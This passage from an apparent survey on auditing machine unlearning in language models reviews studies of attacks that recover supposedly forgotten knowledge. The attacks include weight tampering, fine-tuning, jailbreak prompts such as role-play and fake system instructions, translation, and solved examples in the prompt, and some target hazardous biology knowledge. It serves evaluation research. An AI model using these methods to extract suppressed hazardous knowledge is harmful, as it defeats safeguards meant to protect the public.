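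On one dataset, the search recovered 96% of the forgotten questions even though NPO's answers had no words in common with the forgotten ones. Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that refuses only when a user connects a certain patient with HIV treatment. The refusal reveals no medical record, but it discloses the association that somebody wanted hidden. A model can therefore meet the criterion for forgetting and still fail to protect the person who asked for deletion. For personal data, the auditor should decide in advance whether the fact of removal is also secret.

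### Testing with more access than the attacker has

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the best argument that a company that never releases its weights should still test attacks that need them. Che, Casper and colleagues used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model along the way for each method. A publicly released model brought the total to 65.

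Five of their attacks worked through the prompt. Three of these searched automatically for token strings, one used text proposed by another language model, and one was written by hand. The other six tampered with the model. Two altered its activations or the numbers that represent its input, one deleted weights, and three fine-tuned it.

A method called representation rerouting had the best balance between removing biology knowledge and keeping other abilities. The strongest prompt attack raised the resulting model's WMDP biology score from 26% to 28%, while the strongest tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original 70%. An auditor with only the five prompt attacks would probably have passed this model.

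The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then compared fine-tuning with a proprietary prompt attack run by staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The rest of the team could not see the attack's details. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Tampering can therefore give a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompt attacks might achieve.

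In principle, this pattern should hold without exception. A prompt affects the answer only through the activations, so an attacker with full control of the activations could reproduce the effect of any prompt and do at least as well as the best one. But an auditor never finds the best possible attack, only the best one from a limited search, and that attack can do worse than some prompts. This happened once with the known attacks and five times with the secret one. The "upper estimate" therefore usually held in these experiments, but it is not guaranteed.

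The evidence is also fairly narrow, because all 65 models descend from one base model and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. The estimate can be far too high to be useful on its own. A gap between 28% and 66% is equally consistent with an undiscovered prompt that recovers everything and with no such prompt existing.

Milder forms of tampering can help predict how well a model will resist prompt attacks. Models that were vulnerable to altered activations, deleted weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all 11 attacks, which suggests that many of the attacks exploit related weaknesses. Che and colleagues predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under four other attacks. The correlation between predicted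 and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. The gain is modest, but attacks on activations need less computation. Each ran the model 600 times, compared with at least 2,560 times for the gradient-based prompt searches.

### When the test exceeds the claim

A developer could fairly object that this approach fails methods for not withstanding attacks they were never meant to withstand. RMU, for example, was designed on the assumption that the attacker has no access to the weights.

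Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO) shows most clearly why the attacker's access matters. A small classifier checks each prompt, and if the topic is forbidden, the system adds noise to the input before the language model processes it. Its designers assumed black-box access, meaning the attacker sees only outputs, and wanted those outputs to resemble a retrained model's. ECO had the best WMDP results of the methods that Łucki and colleagues considered, but they excluded it from their tests because it leaves the original weights unchanged. In their view, it is a safety filter with an unusual form of refusal. They also suggested ways to get past the classifier but did not test them.

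Both sides are right about different claims. Anyone with ECO's weights can switch off the classifier, so the knowledge is still in the model. Only attacks through a chat product can show whether its customers can reach that knowledge. An auditor should give a verdict on each claim and state the level of access it assumes. If tampering recovers the knowledge where prompts have failed, the product has not failed the test, but the auditor has good reason to keep searching for prompts that work.

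Passing at a higher level is more informative because a model that withstands a competent attack on its weights will probably withstand prompts too, provided it still works. In the tests by Che and colleagues, a method called TAR limited the strongest tampering attack to 36%, but the model's conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12.

### Means "reasonably likely to be used"

European data-protection law offers a way to decide how much access to assume an attacker has. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps keep the law's application consistent across countries, when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside the law's scope. The EDPB responded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A company claiming that its model no longer contains anyone's data would face much the same test, although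 whether a model is anonymous is a different question from whether unlearning worked.

The EDPB requires that the probability of someone extracting a person's data directly from the model and the probability of someone obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, both be insignificant for everyone in the training data. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. The relevant factors include how the company releases the model, the cost and time of an attack, the available technology, and any additional information the attacker may have. A saved copy of the base model would seem to count as additional information.

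The EDPB accepts that regulators may demand less testing for an internal model that only employees can use than for a public one, which an unknown number of people may attack by unknown methods. But it says a company's assessment should cover direct access to the model and unintended third parties who might get hold of it, as well as the interface the company intended to offer. A filter on outputs may reduce the risk from queries without reducing the risk of direct extraction.

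The EDPB also says that successful tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Since the standard takes account of technological developments, a model that passes this year could fail later even if its weights don't change.

An auditor should therefore write down who could plausibly obtain each level of access, and at what cost, and treat that as the deployment standard. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so the auditor has to choose one.

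### Where changing the weights stops being elicitation

An attacker with the most access can train the model, which can add knowledge as well as bring it out. Other forms of tampering carry less of this risk, but an alteration tuned to a single question might still push the model towards the correct multiple-choice option whether or not it knows the answer. Che and colleagues therefore required each attack to use the same alteration for all questions.

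Łucki and colleagues count fine-tuning as evidence only if the data has little to do with the target knowledge, which they judge by subject matter. They allow general biology and Wikipedia articles but not papers from the forget set. Fine-tuning on even ten general-biology examples raised RMU's score to 61.6%.

Some of the fine-tuning in the study by Che and colleagues used forget-set papers, so their upper estimates may include some re-teaching. It is unlikely to explain most of the effect. A single training step on 64 excerpts from non-hazardous biology papers raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, and so little text could hardly teach that much. (The paper's headline claim is that 16 steps suffice to undo unlearning, though its appendix also lists runs of 25 and 50.)

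A control model never trained on the knowledge would separate the two effects, but every model in that study came from the same Llama model, which already had the knowledge. An auditor with such a control should give it the same fine-tuning and count only the amount by which the unlearned model's score exceeds the control's. Without a control, an auditor can use fine-tuning on forget-set material to measure how quickly a model relearns, but not to establish that the knowledge was still there.

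## Rewording, jailbreak prompts and translation

The easiest attacks change only the text that a user types. An auditor should try them first, since anyone with access to a chat product can do the same.

Rewording, jailbreak prompts and translation can elicit a fact after unlearning because an unlearning method trains the model on a limited set of sentences. It lowers the probability of an answer, or scrambles the activations, when the input resembles the forget set. If the model has only learned to react to certain wording, a different wording may avoid that reaction, whereas the form of the question shouldn't matter once the fact itself has been removed.

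### Rewording and filler text

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland tested two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. LLMU is gradient ascent with a penalty for diverging from the base model on other text. They rewrote multiple-choice questions as poems and as conversations, swapped technical terms for everyday words, put unrelated text in front of the question, and translated the questions and options into 11 languages. Swapping the technical terms tests whether technical vocabulary is what stops the model from answering.

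Their headline result is that simple changes to the prompt can raise accuracy more than tenfold. Much of that increase comes from the scoring. They counted unusable answers as wrong, and they generally looked for unlearned models that scored below 20%, although guessing would give 25%. A model usually scores that low because it fails to pick a letter, so any prompt that makes it pick one will raise the score, even if it picks at random.

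Jang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each unusable answer as 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The last column below shows three of Doshi and Stickland's results rescored by this rule. The number of questions the model answered was calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model and most effective prompt | Published score | Share of questions answered | Score with credit for guessing |
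|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr after RMU, biology, in Hindi | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 30% → 31% |
| Llama after LLMU, biology, in Hindi | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 27% → 43% |
| Llama after LLMU, cybersecurity, in Farsi | 1.0% → 17.8% | 2% → 38% | 26% → 33% |

The apparent doubling for RMU disappears. Jang and colleagues later tested the same RMU model with Hindi translations and also found no gain. The LLMU results still hold. The cybersecurity score of 17.8% looks worse than guessing, but the model left some questions unanswered and got about 47% of the rest right, which shows real knowledge.

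Jang and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, applying eight unlearning methods to models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama-3 families. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, for the rewriting. The table gives their results for all eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, counting the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. RMU+LAT adds training against altered activations to RMU. RepNoise, RR (the representation rerouting from the previous section) and PB&J are other ways of changing the weights. The last column shows results on a 100-question version of the general exam MMLU.

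| Method | Plain question | Hindi filler in front | Best other rewording | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 38.7% (English filler) | 58.1% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 27.6% | 29.9% (technical terms removed) | 53.3% |
| RMU+LAT | 30.0% | 27.7% | 31.7% (terms replaced by letters) | 50.1% |
| TAR | 27.1% | 31.0% | 29.5% (English filler) | 49.6% |
| RR | 32.4% | 32.3% | 32.7% (Latin filler) | 58.5% |
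| PB&J | 32.3% | 32.2% | 35.2% (poem) | 61.2% |
| GradDiff | 27.4% | 24.8% | 28.8% (terms replaced by letters) | 45.6% |
| RepNoise | 25.3% | 24.7% | 26.8% (Latin filler) | 37.2% |

Except with ELM, no prompt raised any method's score by more than four points. On a test of this length, the best of ten useless prompts would beat the plain question by about two points by chance. The low exam scores for RepNoise and GradDiff suggest that those models resist rewording partly because they have become less capable overall. With only 100 exam questions, differences of a few points between the other methods mean little.

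ELM failed on every model that Jang and colleagues tried, so the weakness seems to lie in the method. Hindi filler raised its score from 29% to 47% on Mistral-7B and from 34% to 59% on the Llama-3-8B base model. On Zephyr, Hindi filler raised the score to 57.3%, as reported at the start, while equally irrelevant English and Latin filler raised it to about 39%. It is unclear why Hindi works best. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the text splits into tokens may disrupt the suppression, but they did not test this.

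RMU's flat scores are weaker evidence of removal than they appear, because the activation attack of Łucki and colleagues shows that an RMU-trained model can pass all of these rewording tests and still contain the knowledge.

Finer changes in wording matter too. In the English questions of TOFU, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, made one grammatical change at a time, with 24 kinds of change and an unaltered version for comparison. After SimNPO, one model gave the right answer a probability of 0.83 when the prompt told it to name an author born in Baku on a certain date, but 0.62 when the prompt asked for the name as a question with the details reordered. (These probabilities are adjusted for the length of the answer.)

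After unlearning, rewordings that change a modal verb, such as "can" or "could", left the right answer most accessible in all three model families, beating other rewordings of the same question 68% of the time. But they had won 78% of the time before unlearning, so these questions were easier for the models from the start. Moving information into a subordinate clause is more likely to exploit a real gap in the unlearning, because its win rate rose from 54.5% to 58.8%. An auditor can check whether a rewording exploits a gap by also testing it on the base model.

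Changing the script had a much larger effect. Hindi is written in Devanagari or, informally, in Latin letters. Skow and colleagues unlearned TOFU facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters, with the answers kept in Devanagari. For one question about an author's genre, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001. When the same question was written in Devanagari, the probability fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. The two versions have the same words, so the method had suppressed the model's response to certain characters and left the fact almost untouched. The pattern held for both SimNPO and RMU across 16 training runs.

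### Open questions and multiple choice

The form of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. A model trained to say "I don't know" learns to give that reply to open questions, and has less opportunity to use it when given a list of options. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* that such a model can decline an open question and still pick the right answer from a list.

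One study tested models that read images as well as text, using fictitious people with photographs and biographies. Gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter model cut the overlap between its answers to open questions and the correct answers from 0.61 to 0.22, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same people fell only from 62% to 53%. An audit that used only open questions would have missed most of the knowledge the model retained.

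Chen and colleagues also say that an unlearned model should rank the right answer neither first nor last, since consistently ranking it last would also reveal it. Their method scored 1.7% on multiple choice with a smaller model. Random guessing would score far higher, so the model either declined to choose or avoided the right option. An auditor should find out which by checking the probability the model assigns to each option and shuffling the options.

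### Jailbreak and reasoning prompts

Jailbreak prompts invent a role, claim special authority, pretend that the safety rules are off, or start the answer and leave the model to continue. These techniques can't supply missing information, so if one works, the model still contained the answer but wasn't producing it.

Unlearning methods can differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In the tests by Diamant and colleagues described earlier, jailbreaks barely helped against RMU but undid most of SimNPO's effect.

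Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested four unlearning methods against eight families of attack prompt. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the TOFU authors, then used each method to try to make it forget two of them, who account for 40 questions. A second language model wrote the attack prompts and revised those that failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. AltPO, one of the four methods, lowers the probability of the true answer and rewards plausible false ones.

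| Type of prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight types, on average | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Role-play | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Appeal to authority | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Fake system instruction | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Direct request | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Hypothetical scenario | 80.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
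| Multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 60.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Text to complete | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |

The base model averaged 87.5%. SimNPO had a p-value of 0.999 on TOFU's own statistical test, meaning it was practically indistinguishable from a control model never trained on the data to be forgotten. Gupta and colleagues conclude that strong results on standard tests give a false sense of security.

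Some of the published answers support this because they are too specific to be likely guesses. One model correctly stated that a fictitious author had won the Prix Goncourt. Another repeated word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had shaped his style.

The percentages are much less trustworthy. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, for which the "recovered" answer is Kuwait City. Another successful attack elicited the answer that Basil is male. A model that had never seen the author could easily have given both answers. The study reports no attack success rate for a never-trained control, which would show how many of the 40 questions have this problem.

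The judge also makes serious mistakes. It gave 0.74 to an answer that described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. It gave only 0.41 to an answer that repeated the correct answer word for word. No threshold could separate right from wrong answers with scores like these. A human reader agreed with the automatic verdict on seven of ten answers, but ten answers are too few to estimate the error rate. Rybak and colleagues, whose attack this study follows, did not count ambiguous answers as leaks, even when they scored about 0.8.

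The differences between prompt types need similar caution. In the sample of ten, the "multiple choice" prompt listed no options and the "step-by-step" prompt asked for a summary, apparently because the attacking model had rewritten them. The low scores in those two rows therefore don't show that multiple choice or reasoning is a weak attack. The four methods tended to leak on different questions, and this finding should be more reliable. The correlation between any two methods' leakage scores was at most 0.29, so an auditor can't test one method and assume that the same facts are safe or unsafe under another.

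Reasoning prompts need a separate test. When a model writes out intermediate steps, it produces related facts, which can lead it back to an answer it would not have given immediately. The clearest case so far is Maharjan and Liu's finding that reasoning models wrote out the names of well-known people they had supposedly forgotten. The auditor has to score the reasoning as well as the final reply, because a user who can see the steps can read the name there.

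Other prompts leave out the name that the unlearning targeted. RWKU, a benchmark for making models forget 200 famous real people, includes adversarial probes of this general kind. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) built a similar set for Llama-3.1-8B in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. Some of their prompts use aliases, descriptions, relationships or a masked name, while others apply pressure, spread the question over several turns or switch language.

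| Model | Names the person in ordinary use | Recovery under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 63.9% |
| ReGLU | 1.5% | 72.1% |
| OPT-OUT | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| LUNAR | 56.1% | 70.2% |
| SimNPO | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| ERUF (their own method) | 1.1% | 20.2% |

ReGLU almost never named the person, so it would have passed an ordinary audit, but under attack it did no better than the untreated model. ERUF did much better, though attacks still recovered 20% of the information. It was weakest against prompts that used other languages, several turns or pressure. Three of the unlearned models have higher recovery rates than the base model. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught them anything, so differences of about ten points on this measure may not mean much. Prompts that describe a person also contain clues, and without a control model that was never trained on the information, it is hard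 to know how much of the 20% ERUF inferred from them.

### Questions in other languages

Developers usually unlearn in English, but their models can answer in dozens of languages, so Lynch and colleagues questioned WHP in Spanish and Russian. Whether unlearning carries over to other languages depends on how a model stores facts. As *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) explains, if a fact in two languages relies on overlapping sets of weights, removing it in one language may remove it in the other. If the overlap is only partial, some of the fact may survive.

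In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) examined where unlearning changes a multilingual model. Earlier research suggests that the first layers convert text into a form largely shared between languages, the middle layers work on that shared form, and the last layers convert the result into a particular language. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning left the shared form largely intact and mostly altered the later layers. A model that can no longer state a fact in English may therefore still be able to state it in Turkish.

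To measure the effect, they translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, made it forget two authors in the same or another language, and then questioned it in all five. The unlearning method trained the model to prefer "I don't know". A separate model scored whether each answer meant the same as the true one.

A model that is weak in a language can look as if it has forgotten. In their results, a model taught in English scored 93 in English before unlearning, but only 14 in Chinese, 11 in German, 15 in Russian and 10 in Turkish. After unlearning in English, it scored 4 in German. This low score is poor evidence that forgetting spread to German, because the model could hardly answer in German before unlearning. The auditor must therefore also score the model in each test language before unlearning. A translated attack is informative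 only in languages where the model clearly outperformed a never-trained control at that stage.

The fairest comparisons in this study use questions in the language the model learned the facts in, because the starting score is high. The table shows what remained, calculated from the published changes.

| Language of learning and questions | Before unlearning | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
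|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 86 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 87 | 4 | 80 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 89 | 84 | 5 | 92 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 82 | 70 | 83 | 4 |

Unlearning works in the language used for it but transfers poorly to most others. If a model learned a person's details from Chinese text and the developer ran the unlearning in English, users could still retrieve all of those details in Chinese. Transfer also depends on the direction, since unlearning in English removed 55 points in Turkish, but unlearning in Turkish removed only 16 in English.

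Xiang and colleagues conclude that transfer is strongest between languages that share a script and a family. In this table, script looks more important than family. Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, lost at least as much as German. Russian, which is distantly related to English but uses a different alphabet, lost only 10 points. Five languages are too few to be sure, and the amount of each language in the model's original training may explain some of the differences. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) also found that forgetting stays mostly within one language, with partial transfer between similar ones such as English and French, and attributes this to both linguistic closeness and the amount of available text.

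The largest study, by Skow and colleagues, covers 174 combinations of language and script and deals with the problem of weak languages directly. They fine-tuned three small models in each of 27 languages, and trained a matching control without the forget set for each of the 81 results. Their measure of what remains is

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O),

where p is the average probability of the right answer and the subscripts stand for the unlearned model (U), the control (O) and the model before unlearning (FT). R is 0 if the unlearned model matches the control and 1 if unlearning changed nothing. Languages in which the model never had much access to the facts drop out of the comparison of remaining access. That was a large group, because on average the models had gained usable access in only 53.5% of the other languages.

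The next table gives R as a percentage, after each method had removed the facts almost completely in the language used for unlearning.

| Method | Same language | Only the question translated | Question and answer translated | Worst single language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 3% | 9% | 18% | 49% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 4% | −11% | 26% |
| RMU | 0% | 9% | 37% | 75% |

RMU appeared to resist rewording well in English, but it did worst in other languages, removing at least 90% of the access in only 18% of them. GradDiff's negative figure means that it overshot, making the right answers less likely than in a model that never saw them. These figures are shares of the access a model originally had in each language. Where it had little, even a large remaining share may be a small probability, and a user might rarely see the answer.

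The language with the largest leak also varies between models. For RMU, it was most often Russian (27 of 70 models), followed by English (10). For SimNPO, no language had the largest leak in more than five models, and the most frequent included Kannada, Kamba and North Levantine Arabic. Testing one or two rare languages, a common way to look for gaps in refusal training, would often miss the largest leak.

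Skow and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that examined the answers a user would read. They taught nine models the same facts in six languages, so that each could state most of them in every language, and then used SimNPO to unlearn them. After unlearning in English alone, 55% of the answers across the six languages revealed the facts in full. Unlearning in all six reduced this to 14% but raised the share of gibberish answers from 3% to 17%. A low leak rate in many languages can therefore be another sign of damage to the model, and the auditor should check that it still answers harmless questions in each language.

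Gupta and colleagues translated their 40 questions into seven languages and found leaks in only 2.95% of the answers, against more than 70% for their English jailbreaks. The low rate may not show that unlearning removed the facts. They taught the model the facts in English and report no scores for the other languages from before unlearning, so the model may never have been able to answer in those languages. They also detected leaks by word overlap, which can miss a correct answer that is phrased differently or written in another script. Leakage was 10% in German for all four unlearning methods and zero for all four in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. These identical rates are more likely to result from the model's ability in each language, or from a few guessable questions, than from four methods forgetting equally well.

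Jang and colleagues likewise found that translating the biology questions did little to help with ELM or RMU. Zephyr with ELM scored about 29% on questions in Hindi, but 57% on English questions preceded by Hindi filler. The filler result shows that the knowledge was still in the model, so its removal can't explain the 29%. Either the suppression also worked in Hindi or Zephyr's Hindi is too poor to answer such questions. An auditor would need the base model's score on the Hindi questions to tell which.

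## Examples and hints placed in the prompt

An attacker can also leave the question unchanged and put something relevant in front of it, such as a few solved questions (five in a five-shot prompt) or a passage on a related subject. Unlike Hindi filler, these additions have content, so they can work in more ways, including by revealing the answer.

### How an example could bring knowledge back

Suppose a developer has made a model forget Stephen King, and a user asks who wrote *The Shining*. Adding a passage about a snowbound hotel in Colorado to the prompt might activate enough related knowledge for the model to produce King's name, even though the passage doesn't mention him. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) calls this knowledge entanglement. Concepts are interconnected inside the model, so if unlearning suppresses an answer but leaves its connections to related concepts intact,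 a prompt about those concepts may still elicit it.

Solved examples may also work by giving the model a pattern to continue. A model that has learned to respond to biology questions with gibberish may answer properly after seeing several questions followed by proper answers. Or the examples may teach the model facts it needs, since a solved question about a virus can contain a fact that answers the next question about it.

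Varying how closely the examples relate to the question helps to separate these explanations. If the model learns from the examples, those closest to the question should help most, and examples about law shouldn't help with biology at all. If the examples only get the model to answer, their subject should hardly matter. An auditor who takes every example from one source can't tell which explanation is correct.

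Hints can work even when they contain almost no information. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that only emphasizes key words already in the question. Its average recovery rates ranged from 30.7% to 54.4% across six unlearning methods, well above the rates from repeated sampling. Richer hints do not necessarily work better. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried nine kinds of attack on models that had supposedly forgotten famous people. One put background information about the person before the question, and another put a single example question and its answer there. Neither was among the four they singled out as effective on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

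### Examples from unrelated subjects

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland used five-shot prompts from 17 subjects of the general exam MMLU, including law, marketing and mathematics. None was a biology subject, so the model could hardly have learned the answers from the examples.

In one experiment, they used Wikipedia articles to make Llama-3-8B forget biology in general, then tested it on ordinary biology exam questions. The scores include credit for guessing on unanswered questions, as in the previous section. After unlearning with RMU, adding five solved jurisprudence questions to the prompt raised the score from about 29% to 40%. After LLMU, adding five solved chemistry questions raised it from about 32% to 49%. The original model scored 69.6%. Each result is the best of about 40 prompts, which inflates it a little, but the gains are too large to be due to luck.

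On WMDP biology, the best prompt for Llama with RMU contained five elementary mathematics questions as examples. It raised the published score from 10.8% to 21.3%, but accuracy on the questions the model answered only rose from 29.6% to 30.4%. The score rose almost entirely because the model answered more questions.

### Examples at three distances from the question

Diamant and colleagues varied the relation in WMDP++, their extension of WMDP. They applied five unlearning methods (RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad) to Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. OrthoGrad adjusts each unlearning step so that it does not work against training on the retain set.

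Each WMDP biology question was preceded by solved questions from one of three sources: the WMDP biology set, a set of 100 safe questions on neighbouring topics, or high-school and college biology from MMLU. The most probable of the four answer letters counted as the model's answer.

| Model and method | No examples | WMDP examples | Safe near-topic examples | General biology examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
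| Llama, base model | 69.1% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama, RMU | 25.0% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 29.6% | 34.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5% | 24.7% | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.8% |
| Zephyr, base model | 65.9% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 28.6% |
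| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 39.7% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6% | 26.6% | 26.8% | 26.7% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 28.8% |

ELM failed most clearly on Zephyr. Examples from all three sources raised the model's score, and the least related examples raised it most, recovering about three quarters of the accuracy that ELM had removed. The three sources ranked in the same order for Llama with ELM, but the effects were smaller. WMDP examples lowered Llama's score by about four points, and general biology examples raised it by about six.

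This order is the opposite of what re-teaching would produce, because WMDP questions contain the most information useful for answering other WMDP questions, and college biology contains much less. The base models' results are also evidence against re-teaching, since no set of examples changed their scores by more than 2.3 points.

Examples from WMDP may make the erased subject more obvious and keep ELM's suppression active, while general biology starts the model on material it still handles fairly well. That would explain the order, though it needs a direct test.

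Jang and colleagues had earlier put five solved WMDP biology questions, all excluded from the test, before each test question and found this ineffective against both RMU and ELM on Zephyr. Their examples came from the least effective source in WMDP++, so an audit limited to that source could miss most of the knowledge ELM leaves behind. In the tests by Diamant and colleagues, ELM's score also varied with the number of examples, generally rising as they added more, then dropping slightly at the highest counts.

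### When a model repeats one letter

Many of the other scores in the table are suspiciously alike. Of the 30 scores for unlearned models given examples, 12 are either 24.67% or 24.74%, which is 314 or 315 correct answers out of 1,273. A model guessing at random would get one of those two totals about one time in twenty.

The most likely explanation is that these models gave the same letter nearly every time. If that letter is the right answer to 314 of the questions, any model that always chooses it will score 24.67%, regardless of its knowledge. The results of Jang and colleagues support this explanation, since their versions of Llama treated with GradDiff, RepNoise and RMU+LAT also scored exactly 24.67% on some rewordings of the same benchmark.

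The safe near-topic questions provide a second check, because the models are supposed to answer these correctly. Diamant and colleagues tested them with examples from two of the sources.

| Model and method | No examples | WMDP examples | Safe near-topic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama, RMU | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama, ELM | 48% | 33% | 46% |
| Llama, NPO | 36% | 25% | 25% |
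| Llama, SimNPO | 29% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 38% | 25% | 25% |
| Zephyr, base model | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 47% | 26% | 25% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 28% | 77% | 93% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 67% | 25% | 25% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 36% | 26% | 25% |

Of the 20 scores for unlearned models given examples, 14 are exactly 25%, which is what a model would score by always choosing the same letter if the right answers are spread evenly over A to D. Zephyr with SimNPO answered 67% of the safe questions correctly without examples and 25% with them. Adding a few solved biology questions to the prompt can't have erased the model's knowledge, so the examples must have disrupted the way it answers.

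Diamant and colleagues conclude that solved examples generally fail to recover knowledge from models unlearned with methods other than ELM, but for most of these models the test could not have detected a recovery. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) follows the usual rule that lower WMDP accuracy implies more successful forgetting, which would count a model that answers every question with the same letter as having forgotten. An auditor should record such a score as no result.

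The format of the examples may have contributed. In the sample prompt for WMDP++, the solved example gives its answer in words and lists no options, while the test question is scored on a letter. The base models handled this mismatch, but unlearned models may be more easily disrupted by it.

The collapse can also happen without any examples. After RMU removed cybersecurity knowledge from Llama, the model scored 26.57% on plain WMDP cybersecurity questions, and several of its jailbreak scores in WMDP++ are the same. It also scored 25% on safe near-topic questions and 23% on MMLU, so it had lost the ability to take multiple-choice tests in general.

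For Zephyr with ELM, examples had the opposite effect and restored its answers to both safe and hazardous questions. The recovery on WMDP is still real, because a model needs the knowledge to choose the right option in 56% of cases. The 93% on safe questions deserves less weight, because both base models got nearly all of those questions right even though they are meant to require professional expertise. The wording of the options may reveal the answers, and solved examples from the same set could teach a model to spot the pattern.

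### Checking for a broken answer format

A model can score at chance on multiple-choice letters and still have considerable knowledge of the subject. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a version of Llama-3-8B treated with TAR. The model got about 25% on WMDP biology when scored by letter probabilities. When they put the same questions in Llama's chat format, it mostly replied in free text, and accuracy was above 45% once GPT-4o or human readers extracted the answers. A later version of the TAR model no longer had this weakness, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

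Jang and colleagues compared letter probabilities with written output, but the comparison would not have revealed this weakness. Both measures used only the first token of the reply, so they would have missed an answer given in prose.

The simplest check is to count how often the model chooses each letter. Reisizadeh and colleagues published such counts for WMDP biology with "I don't know" as a fifth option, scoring the text of each option instead of its letter. The RMU model chose "I don't know" 62.5% of the time and split its remaining choices almost evenly among the other four options. This shows that the model avoided the questions but did not fixate on one position.

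Changing the order of the options is a stronger check. Chen and colleagues made four versions of each question, so that each option appeared once under each letter, and averaged the results. A model that always answers B is therefore right on one of the four versions. They also subtracted the model's preference for each letter before ranking the options.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a test of ten multiple-choice questions, each asked with its four answer options in all 24 possible orders. The base model got 227 of the 240 versions right, and the unlearned model got 114. Always choosing the same letter would have gotten exactly 60 right, so the unlearned model still had some access to the answers.

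Reordering can itself elicit knowledge that unlearning has suppressed only in the original order. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), the unlearned models got some science questions wrong in the original order but answered 25% of these correctly in every rotated and reversed order, compared with 6% for a retrained model.

Increases in accuracy need checking too. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes altering a model's activations to undo RMU and then reading the explanations behind a small sample of the answers that changed. Only 40% of the explanations supported the right answer, and another 37% were contradictory or incoherent. Explanations for answers that were already right were contradictory or incoherent just as often, so much of the incoherence came from the damaged model.

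### What to record

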